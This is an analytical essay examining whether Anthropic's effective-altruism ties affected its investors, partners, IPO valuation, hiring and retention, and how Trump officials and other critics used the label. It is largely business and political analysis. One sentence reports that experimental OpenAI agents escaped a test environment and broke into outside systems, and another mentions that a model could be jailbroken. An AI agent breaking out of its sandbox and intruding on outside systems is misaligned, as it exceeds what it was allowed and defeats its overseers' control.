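In the most explicitly political refusal, 1789 Capital, a conservative venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly declined to invest in Anthropic on ideological grounds. Neither the refusal nor the reason is confirmed, but the firm's general approach suggests what its objection would have been. Trump Jr. has spoken of rejecting major deals "where the ethoses don't align". According to the encyclopedia entry *1789 Capital*, the firm avoids companies it considers too unsupportive of the Trump administration, including OpenAI.

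OpenAI doesn't have the EA label, so if 1789 Capital rejected both companies for the same reason, the reason was loyalty to Trump. Anthropic would then have lost the money because of its partisan image, not its association with effective altruism.

Any investment by 1789 Capital would also have been small. The firm had only recently passed $1 billion in assets when BNN Bloomberg (2025) profiled it in September 2025. If it had put all of that into Anthropic's February round, it would have supplied about 3% of the total.

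If one investor refused, another could take its place, just as a waiting customer can replace a lost one when computing power is short. A month before the May round closed, investors were "clamoring" to get in, according to *Anthropic raises $65 billion, nears $1T valuation ahead of IPO* (2026). An objection to EA would matter only if so many investors shared it that Anthropic had to sell shares at a lower price to fill the round.

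### Business partners

Anthropic's business partners were in a more awkward position than its investors, because many of them also sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth's post was followed a few days later by a much narrower formal notice. Amodei said the notice covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026). On that reading, Nvidia could keep selling chips to Anthropic, and other companies could keep using Claude for civilian work.

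Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept offering Claude after the Pentagon ban. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could continue to offer Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Google kept it on Vertex AI and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and GovCloud, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. These decisions didn't take much courage, since each company was doing what its lawyers said it could. Still, the designation gave any partner that wanted to drop Anthropic about as good an excuse as it was likely to find.

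The partners that pulled back did so in defense work. Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, said it would follow the president's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system the military uses to select targets, and by September the Pentagon said Maven no longer used Claude. Any supplier under the same designation would have lost this business, regardless of its ties to effective altruism. Whether EA helped bring about the designation is a separate question.

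Amazon hedged the most. It supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells Claude to its own customers and owns a stake worth many billions, and Anthropic is the largest user of its Trainium chips. Yet Jassy stayed neutral in front of Hegseth and, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the administration acted against the company in June. The administration's export controls led Anthropic to take its models offline for a time.

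That episode is hard to blame on the EA label, because the government accused Anthropic of not being careful enough, while effective altruists in AI are usually accused of being too frightened of the technology. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic knew people could jailbreak its model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and released it anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

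Wall Street firms did more business with Anthropic in 2026. Funds run by Blackstone and Goldman Sachs had already invested in September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025). In 2026 both firms entered a joint venture with the company, and Blackstone also invested in the May funding round. Blackstone then joined the investment firm Apollo and the chip designer Broadcom in a plan to pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. The Information describes that plan as a risky attempt by Broadcom to increase demand for its chips. Such firms have large compliance departments and many clients with political opinions. They could have invested in another AI developer if they had thought the association with EA was dangerous.

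### The IPO and the limits of a share price

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its record IPO and set aside up to 20% of them for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. It had warned buyers about its political trouble in the S-1. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19. They closed at just over $97, up 17% from the IPO price, on a day when the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*.

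A first-day gain looks good for a company, but it also means that the company could have charged more. At the closing price, those 980 million shares would have brought in about $14 billion more. Bankers commonly price IPOs low to make sure the shares sell, so the gain is weak evidence that Anthropic's political enemies made its bankers cautious. The price also soon stopped looking low. The following week the shares touched $73.85, below what IPO buyers had paid, before jumping almost 16% on November 30 to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that they reached $123.18 during trading on December 3.

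That is a swing of roughly $890 billion in the company's value in under two weeks, while its ties to effective altruism did not change. More swings are likely. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, points to insider sales and the coming end of lock-ups, the agreements that stop early shareholders from selling right after an IPO.

Comparing the valuation with revenue is more useful. Investors paid about 20 times annual revenue in the February 2026 round and 21 times in the May round, if annual revenue is taken as four times that quarter's revenue. At the November IPO they paid about 22 times, based on third-quarter revenue. The multiple therefore changed little through the designation, the export controls and the September memo against EA. If investors had suddenly become much more afraid of the company's politics, we would expect it to fall, unless something else improved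 enough to make up for it. Unusually fast sales growth could have done so in May, but that explanation is less likely for November, after growth had slowed.

This comparison only detects changes. Anthropic's EA ties were publicly known by 2023, and if investors have discounted the price by the same few percent ever since, the multiple would look just as steady. Comparing it with OpenAI's doesn't reveal a discount either. Investors paid about 83 times 2025 revenue for Anthropic in February and about 65 times for OpenAI in March. But Anthropic's faster growth justified a higher multiple, and nobody knows how much higher.

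A share price reflects the profits that investors expect after allowing for political risk, so we can't tell from the price alone how much risk they see. Suppose investors see no political risk and think Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. They would arrive at the same price if they thought it would be worth $1.6 trillion without government interference, but saw a one in eight chance of a crackdown that would halve that value. Seven-eighths of $1.6 trillion plus one-eighth of $0.8 trillion is $1.5 trillion, so political risk would be costing shareholders $100 billion.

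The EA label would account for only part of that $100 billion. If a tenth of the risk of a crackdown came from the label, removing it would add $10 billion to the company's value. Anthropic itself would lose less than that, because a low share price costs a company money only on the shares it is selling. In the IPO, it would have lost a little over $500 million, less than 1% of what it raised. The share price has moved by more than ten times that percentage in a single day.

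## Did the association make hiring harder or easier?

Anthropic recruits and keeps staff better than its main rivals, according to the best available figures. Good AI researchers can work almost anywhere, so Anthropic would probably have struggled to hire them if its reputation embarrassed them. It is much harder to tell how much effective altruism contributed to its lead.

### Retention and recruitment

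The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of some 650 million people. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

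Most people who get an offer from Anthropic take it. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) gives acceptance rates of 88% for technical jobs and 95% for "go-to-market" jobs such as sales and marketing. The 95% rate suggests that much of Anthropic's appeal has little to do with EA or AI safety, which one might expect to attract researchers more than salespeople. The rate for technical jobs could be lower because engineers probably had more competing offers.

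TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, whose first two years were over by early 2025. Most of them stayed through FTX's collapse and Altman's dismissal, but the figure can't show how staff reacted to the political attacks of 2026. These recruits also joined a small company with little or nothing to sell, and were probably more attached to its mission than later recruits.

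Newer figures are scarce. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention rates for individual AI developers. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) gives exactly the same percentages for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as a year earlier, so the data are probably the same too.

The best evidence from 2026 is a recruiter's ranking and a list of famous names. In August the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked Anthropic as the US technology company whose staff are hardest to poach, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and DeepMind came next. Palantir is a military contractor not associated with effective altruism, so a company's staff can be hard to poach without that association.

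*Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists executives who joined from those companies in the first half of the year. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced his move in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures, followed in June. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026) describes how so many well-known people were joining that it became a joke. After a false report that the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey had joined Anthropic, people online began announcing that Albert Einstein had too. All this happened after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

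### What career profiles can show

SignalFire calculates its retention rates from public LinkedIn profiles. It finds everyone who lists a start date at a company and checks whether they still list the job two years later. This method counts people who leave and forget to update their profiles as having stayed, and it misses people who never had a profile.

Another problem is that the numbers may be small. If 150 of Anthropic's early recruits had usable profiles, its two-point lead over DeepMind would be three people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI would be about 20 people, which is harder to attribute to chance. DeepMind's rate may also partly reflect its contracts, since Fortune (2025) mentions strict noncompete agreements among the methods that rival companies used to keep researchers.

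Ratios of people moving between two companies can also mislead. Suppose DeepMind has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 400, and 2% of each group moves to the other company in a year. Forty people go to Anthropic and eight go to DeepMind, a ratio of five to one, even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to move. SignalFire doesn't say in its notes on method whether it adjusted for company size. It does concede that some of the imbalance was expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff.

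Above all, a LinkedIn profile doesn't show why someone works where they do. SignalFire credits Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, career paths that don't force people into management, and developers' fondness for Claude. It mentions neither safety nor effective altruism. But these explanations are guesses too. SignalFire was writing partly for startups that wanted something to copy, so it may have emphasized practices like flexible working over factors that are harder to copy, such as a decade of friendships with effective altruists.

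### Recruits from the EA and safety world

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. He explains the decision at length, including the arguments against it, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

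His main reason was the work itself. He thinks deciding how an AI should behave as it becomes more capable than people is a new kind of philosophical problem that suits his training. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies build such systems, after years of writing about them from a distance. He acknowledges a serious objection to the job, that better instructions won't help with AIs that ignore them, and most of the danger may come from those AIs.

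Carlsmith also had to decide whether to work for an AI company. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how it tests for danger. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he didn't think his choice depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, since someone can do good work inside a harmful institution.

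None of this required a public EA label. Carlsmith says he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety and because its values were closer to his own. He already knew people who worked on safety there, and he had spent years at a funder that Karnofsky co-founded. These relationships and the company's conduct helped to recruit him, and would have done so even if no journalist had called Anthropic an EA company.

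This network probably hasn't supplied most of Anthropic's staff, given how few employees registered for the EA conference. It matters more for jobs that few people can do, such as research on whether models are deceiving their developers, because many of the people who trained for that work did so within EA and AI safety circles. Carlsmith mentions that some safety advocates worry Anthropic is taking too much of their community's talent, which suggests the company doesn't find these people hard to recruit.

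Amodei says that responsible behavior attracts people from outside these circles too. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited "joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was, in the hope that those companies will copy it. Candidates have good reason to tell a chief executive that they joined for noble reasons, and he has good reason to believe them. Even if he is right, he is describing the appeal of a safety reputation, not the EA label.

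### Pay

Money could explain much of Anthropic's success with staff. Each employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the IPO price, and that an estimated 598 non-founder employees were each worth at least $100 million. Early employees' stakes raise the average considerably, but the prospect of shares like these would give almost anyone a strong reason to stay.

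新智元 reports that Amodei warned staff in 2026 that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission.

The summer of 2025 was a better test of loyalty, because Meta was offering enormous pay to researchers at rival companies. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's employees were staying even though Amodei refused to match those offers, which he said would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Staying turned out to be very profitable, since Anthropic's valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and the IPO. But nobody could have been sure of that at the time, so their decision is some evidence that they were attached to the company, or at least confident in it.

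Anthropic's pay includes donation matching, which is worth more to an effective altruist than to most people. According to an employee, Anthropic matches early employees' gifts at three to one, on up to half of their shares, and later employees' gifts at one to one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10 million in shares donated half of them, Anthropic would add $15 million, so the employee would keep $5 million and charities would get $20 million. Someone who cares as much about a donated dollar as about their own would value the package at $25 million, while a colleague who doesn't want to give anything away would value it at $10 million. The matching helps Anthropic recruit effective altruists, but this advantage comes from a company policy that any rival could adopt.

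### People who refuse to join

Some effective altruists and safety researchers won't work at Anthropic, and some urge others not to. Their main argument is that the company speeds up a race it claims to fear. Anthropic originally justified building large models by saying that safety researchers needed them. Some early backers, including Moskovitz, believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of what AI can do. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. Some employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was Anthropic's strategy at the time, but that the company never promised to do so.

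Critics also doubt that Anthropic's governance would hold under commercial pressure. They say the company has weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy over the years and lobbied to soften AI safety bills in California and New York, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust may be unable to stop the founders. They also worry that employees may be less likely to notice reasons for the company to slow down if their shares would lose a lot of value as a result. Carlsmith took the shares and acknowledged the conflict of interest. He said he was weighing what he could donate, his own freedom and security, and the chance to help his family.

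In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he once faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI, which implies that careful people should be among them. Critics reply that competition will end up determining those choices, whoever builds AI. Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic, is closer to the critics than one might expect. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction.

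Nobody knows how many people Anthropic loses this way. The acceptance rate SignalFire reported implies that about 12% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic turned them down, for all reasons combined. But people with strong moral objections rarely apply, so that figure misses most of them. Former employees may also be an incomplete source, because critics say that some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred people from disparaging the company, and that it backed down only after OpenAI was criticized for doing the same.

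These refusals stem from Anthropic's conduct, since the critics would have the same complaints about a company with no link to EA. The association may make the complaints stronger, because people expect more from a company that seems to share their principles. But it probably does little to help Anthropic's competitors, since someone who refuses to work at Anthropic because it is racing to build dangerous AI is unlikely to take a job at OpenAI instead.

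### Did the EA label put anyone off?

No well-known candidate has said publicly that they turned Anthropic down because of effective altruism. Like customers' silence, this is only weak evidence that the association did no harm. An engineer who thinks effective altruists are self-righteous may assume Anthropic is full of them and never apply. If the association puts off conservatives in particular, Anthropic could also end up with fewer people who understand the administration it has to deal with.

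Anthropic's 2026 hires make a large effect on hiring unlikely. Karpathy and Jumper could have worked almost anywhere, and they joined when Anthropic's politics were constantly in the news. They aren't typical, since famous researchers have less to fear from an employer's reputation than junior engineers do. But if the association seriously repelled technical people, Anthropic should have lost at least some of the people it most wanted to hire, and it kept hiring them.

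### Dependence on a few people

Losing a few particular people could hurt Anthropic much more than having slightly fewer applicants. Amodei's reputation is one of the business risks that Nolan picked out of the S-1. Mowshowitz titled one part of his review of the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing the slogan that OpenAI's employees posted when their board dismissed Altman. The EA label comes largely from the biographies of a few leaders, so Anthropic couldn't get rid of it by changing how it recruits.

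In the S-1, Anthropic presents its unusual structure to investors as part of its commitment to AI safety. That commitment helps attract people who take the dangers of AI seriously, and who may object if the company seems to be ignoring those dangers. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that concern about AI's "catastrophic or existential risks" exists even "within our organization". Employees other than the founders will also get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, so they will be able to object formally as well as leave.

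### Former officials

Anthropic's recruits from government caused a different kind of trouble. The company hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Joe Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's White House adviser on AI, became an outside adviser. Anthropic would probably have wanted them even without any ties to EA, since it sells to governments and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

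These hires were easier for critics to attack than effective altruism alone. EA has no party, and critics have to explain what it is before they can attack it, while the claim "They hired Biden's AI team" is easy to understand and check. Anthropic also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, the same month Trump issued his order against the company.

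But employing Democrats can't fully explain Anthropic's partisan image. OpenAI put Chris Lehane, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House, in charge of its global affairs, and the administration didn't blacklist OpenAI.

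## What do the political attacks on Anthropic say about effective altruism?

There is hardly any record of customers, investors or job candidates avoiding Anthropic because of effective altruism, but several of President Trump's officials and allies have attacked the movement by name since 2025. However, most of them also had a more immediate complaint, and some of their best-known attacks on Anthropic don't mention effective altruism.

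### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

By May 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "AI czar", was linking Anthropic to effective altruism on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts. In the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, he described Open Philanthropy as the funder of many groups that were fronts for "the same underlying EA ideology". He pointed out that Karnofsky, who had handed out the money, was married to Amodei's sister. He said the groups' agenda was "global AI governance", meaning international control over AI and the computing power it needs. He argued that the Biden administration had wanted the same thing, and that some of its most powerful staff now worked at Anthropic.

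Sacks had a more recent reason to be annoyed with Anthropic than its years-old ties to effective altruism. Trump's budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local AI law, and the news site Semafor had just reported that Anthropic was lobbying against it. Mowshowitz, who answered the podcast point by point in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025), took the episode as a warning to Anthropic to back off.

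Sacks's most quoted attack came on October 14, 2025. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of policy, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit your company, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Nothing that Pietsch quotes refers to effective altruism.

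Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that the company also assured the administration that its AI wasn't "woke", so it seems to have thought party politics was part of the problem.

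The October charge fits badly with the one about effective altruism. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, takes Sacks's core claim to be that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". A company that spreads fear as a tactic presumably doesn't believe its own warnings, whereas the usual complaint about effective altruists is that they believe theirs far too much. The podcast hosts had made both accusations within a few minutes. Chamath Palihapitiya said Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, which he called smart, and Sacks then described an ideological movement. Both could be true, since people can hold sincere convictions that happen to be profitable. But the two accusations share an opposition to the regulation Anthropic wants.

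Sacks returned to effective altruism in November. This time he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that EA billionaires had paid for, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a halt, and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, and credited the gap to "propaganda money". (China and the United States differ in a few other ways.)

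### The September 2026 campaign

Effective altruism became an official target in mid-September 2026, just after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called fears of AI a hoax and compared them to "Russiagate" and his impeachments. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

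The slogan and the interview were not independent signs of hostility, because the slogan appeared on the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the job Michael holds. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the slogan was also part of a series of pro-AI memes in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Neither the slogan nor the remarks by Michael that reporters quoted name Anthropic. According to Scribner, the administration argued that the view of AI associated with the movement would put America at risk of falling behind China. Forlini also cites a fear that any slowdown would sink the stock market, and thinks Trump and other opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to laws. That seems right, because attacking everyone worried about AI would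 mean attacking a lot of voters, whereas effective altruists are few, highly educated and, in the 2024 survey of the movement, about 32 years old on average.

### What the White House memo claimed

The most direct attempt to use effective altruism against Anthropic is the memo that Curi and Caputo obtained, written by an unnamed Trump political adviser from outside the White House. The memo began circulating in the week of September 21 and presents effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that "built the AI-doom pipeline".

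According to the adviser, the movement favors foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, hypothetical future people over the living, and "possible machine minds over Americans". These are hostile descriptions of real concerns. Effective altruists do buy malaria nets for people abroad, and some worry about the suffering of shrimp, the interests of people not yet born, or whether an AI could have feelings. Few of them would say that this puts American families last.

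The adviser named Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and linked Daniela to it partly through her husband's old job at Open Philanthropy. The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried and covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but it doesn't connect him or the Amodeis to those issues. The adviser put the names and the topics in the same document and let the reader connect them.

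The part about Amodei exaggerates a real connection. Ord and MacAskill founded the movement, but Amodei was involved very early. Shultz cites a New York Times investigation that traced his involvement through GiveWell to 2008. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Amodei weighed whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults or one vaccinating African children, and guessed that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Daniela's 2017 wedding website described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism".

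Anthropic's leaders have played the connection down. Amodei said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with "that terminology", and Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". No one has shown that any of these statements is strictly false. But that wedding website makes the denials look evasive, so critics can complain about evasiveness as well as about effective altruism. Shultz, who is no ally of Trump's memo writers, does both.

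Conservative commentators went further than the adviser in tying Anthropic to Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) appeared the same month. The "financial" claim has some basis, since FTX supplied most of Anthropic's second funding round. But the "spiritual" claim gets the order wrong, because Amodei got involved with GiveWell about four years before Bankman-Fried's formative lunch with MacAskill, which *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) dates to 2012.

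A second document reached the White House a few days after the memo, before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump on September 27. Its origin is unclear. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that the document accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and presented the Pentagon dispute as proof that he didn't trust the president. It imitated Trump's style, answering Amodei's prediction about job losses with "WRONG!" The article doesn't mention effective altruism. The critics were trying to write something Trump would respond to, and they seem to have chosen to accuse Amodei of disloyalty.

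### How often effective altruism was the main complaint

In the table, "main" marks the primary basis for each attack and "also" marks a secondary one. Effective altruism counts as an "ornament" if the complaint would still stand without any reference to the movement.

| Attack | EA | Warnings and calls for regulation | Party politics | Personality | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks on his podcast, May 2025 | ornament | main | also | | |
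| Sacks's post about fear-mongering, October 2025 | absent | main | | | |
| Sacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", November 2025 | main | also | | | |
| White House officials calling Amodei "too weird", 2026 | absent | | | main | |
| Pentagon slogan, September 2026 | main | | | | |
| Michael on Fox News, September 2026 | main | also | | | |
| White House memo, September 2026 | main | also | also | | |
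| Brief before the dinner, September 2026 | absent | also | main | | also |

Effective altruism is the main basis for four of the eight attacks, incidental to one and absent from three. Of the four based mainly on it, three targeted the movement or AI safety in general, and only the memo also singled out Anthropic's leaders. The memo is therefore the only one of the five attacks on Anthropic or Amodei that is based mainly on effective altruism.

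Some of these classifications are debatable. Sacks spent long enough on Open Philanthropy in the podcast that effective altruism could count as a main ground for that attack, which would make it a main ground in two of the five. The official who called Amodei weird may have had effective altruism in mind. Hegseth's statement of February 27, 2026, which named both Anthropic and effective altruism, would add another attack to the list, but it came out of a contract dispute.

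Opponents seem to have brought up effective altruism when they already had a reason to attack Anthropic, though doing so may still have made the quarrels worse. Sacks mentioned it in May 2025, left it out of his October post and returned to it in November. Hegseth mentioned it in February 2026, and it became a campaign theme that September. Anthropic's ties to the movement barely changed over those sixteen months and, if anything, loosened. The disputes did change, from a budget bill in May 2025 to military contracts in February 2026 and calls for a slowdown in September.

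### The best case for the attackers

The attackers have a serious argument about who funds AI safety. A few donors pay for much of the work, and the people they pay move between funders, nonprofits, AI companies and government. If a member of Congress hears the same warning from ten organizations, but one donor supports eight of them, the warning may represent closer to three independent opinions than ten. The public would want to know about the shared funding, especially if an AI company with close ties to the donors stands to gain from the rules these organizations recommend.

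The most detailed version is Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), an investigation for a conservative student paper at Stanford. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign donations for 2025–26 and the largest source of Obernolte's. On July 28, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

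Wang then traces the connections of the people behind the letter. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political action committee funded mainly by Public First, the group that Anthropic supports.

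Other critics say the same network is also active on the right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Humans First, a group of Trump supporters who want the government to approve powerful AI models before release. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claims that the effective altruism movement has spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

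The shared funding and Anthropic's own political spending are real, but coordination is much harder to establish from this evidence. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, two years after Bankman-Fried's foundation collapsed, so that link shows only that he worked somewhere that had once taken the money. Adler's donation shows only that he and Anthropic supported the same committee. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so the totals for Lieu and Obernolte come from employees and political action committees. Although Wang calls the effort "premeditated", it began with a security failure at OpenAI that effective altruists could exploit but didn't plan.

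The spending totals also measure different things. Weiss-Blatt's figure is for efforts to study or reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The $5.9 billion includes left-of-center political causes and nonprofit grants in general, so much of it may have had nothing to do with AI.

### How the movement's defenders reply

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right about the logic. Shared funding is a reason not to count ten groups as ten independent sources, but it doesn't show whether their warning is correct. Adelstein also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the dangers that EA donors emphasize. That difference suggests the donors didn't buy American public opinion.

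Open Philanthropy said that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that much of its funding promotes scientific progress. Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who leads Humans First, told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed the group's letter. Effective altruists may have helped to start the group, but it's hard to believe that they control Bannon.

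Mowshowitz argued in reply in 2025 that technology investors and Meta spend far more on lobbying than everyone worried about AI combined. There is some newer evidence that opponents of regulation manufacture opinion too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) finds that companies or political groups have probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that favor the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", mostly without disclosure. Its publisher, the Midas Project, is a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, so it is not a neutral source.

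Mowshowitz also said it was false that Anthropic wanted a pause, since Amodei was urging America to beat China and many safety advocates thought he had sold out. That reply is less convincing now, because by September 2026 Amodei was among the executives asking for slower development. Sacks was wrong about Anthropic's position in 2025, but a milder version of his claim would have some merit today.

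The administration has also adopted some of what it attacked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review. The office in charge was the former US AI Safety Institute, which Sacks had listed on his podcast as part of Biden's agenda. This makes it harder to argue that only effective altruists want the government to review AI models.

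The September campaign didn't obviously work either. Forlini says public hostility to AI seemed to grow after it started, and wonders whether the attacks will give effective altruism its biggest platform ever.

### Critics outside the Trump camp

Many people who dislike Trump also dislike effective altruism. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit". The donor has invested in an AI company, which is a reason to oppose regulation regardless of their views on effective altruism.

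Critics on the left have sometimes cited Anthropic's association with effective altruism to deny the company credit. In March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give up its usage limits, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 told readers not to glorify it, because it was aligned with effective altruists. The newsletter quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who has called the movement "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". This is one of the clearest cases of the EA label alone hurting Anthropic, since these critics had the same opponents as Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute and still wouldn't take its side. Anthropic lost some goodwill among people who were already hostile to AI companies.

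Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of effective altruism, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned in September that its IPO would send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres objects mainly to hypocrisy. While MacAskill was publicizing that he gave away half his income, he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book, and the charity he co-founded bought an Oxfordshire mansion for $18.5 million. These are fair complaints about the movement's leaders, but they aren't about anything Anthropic did. The forecast also depends on pledges that can be revoked.

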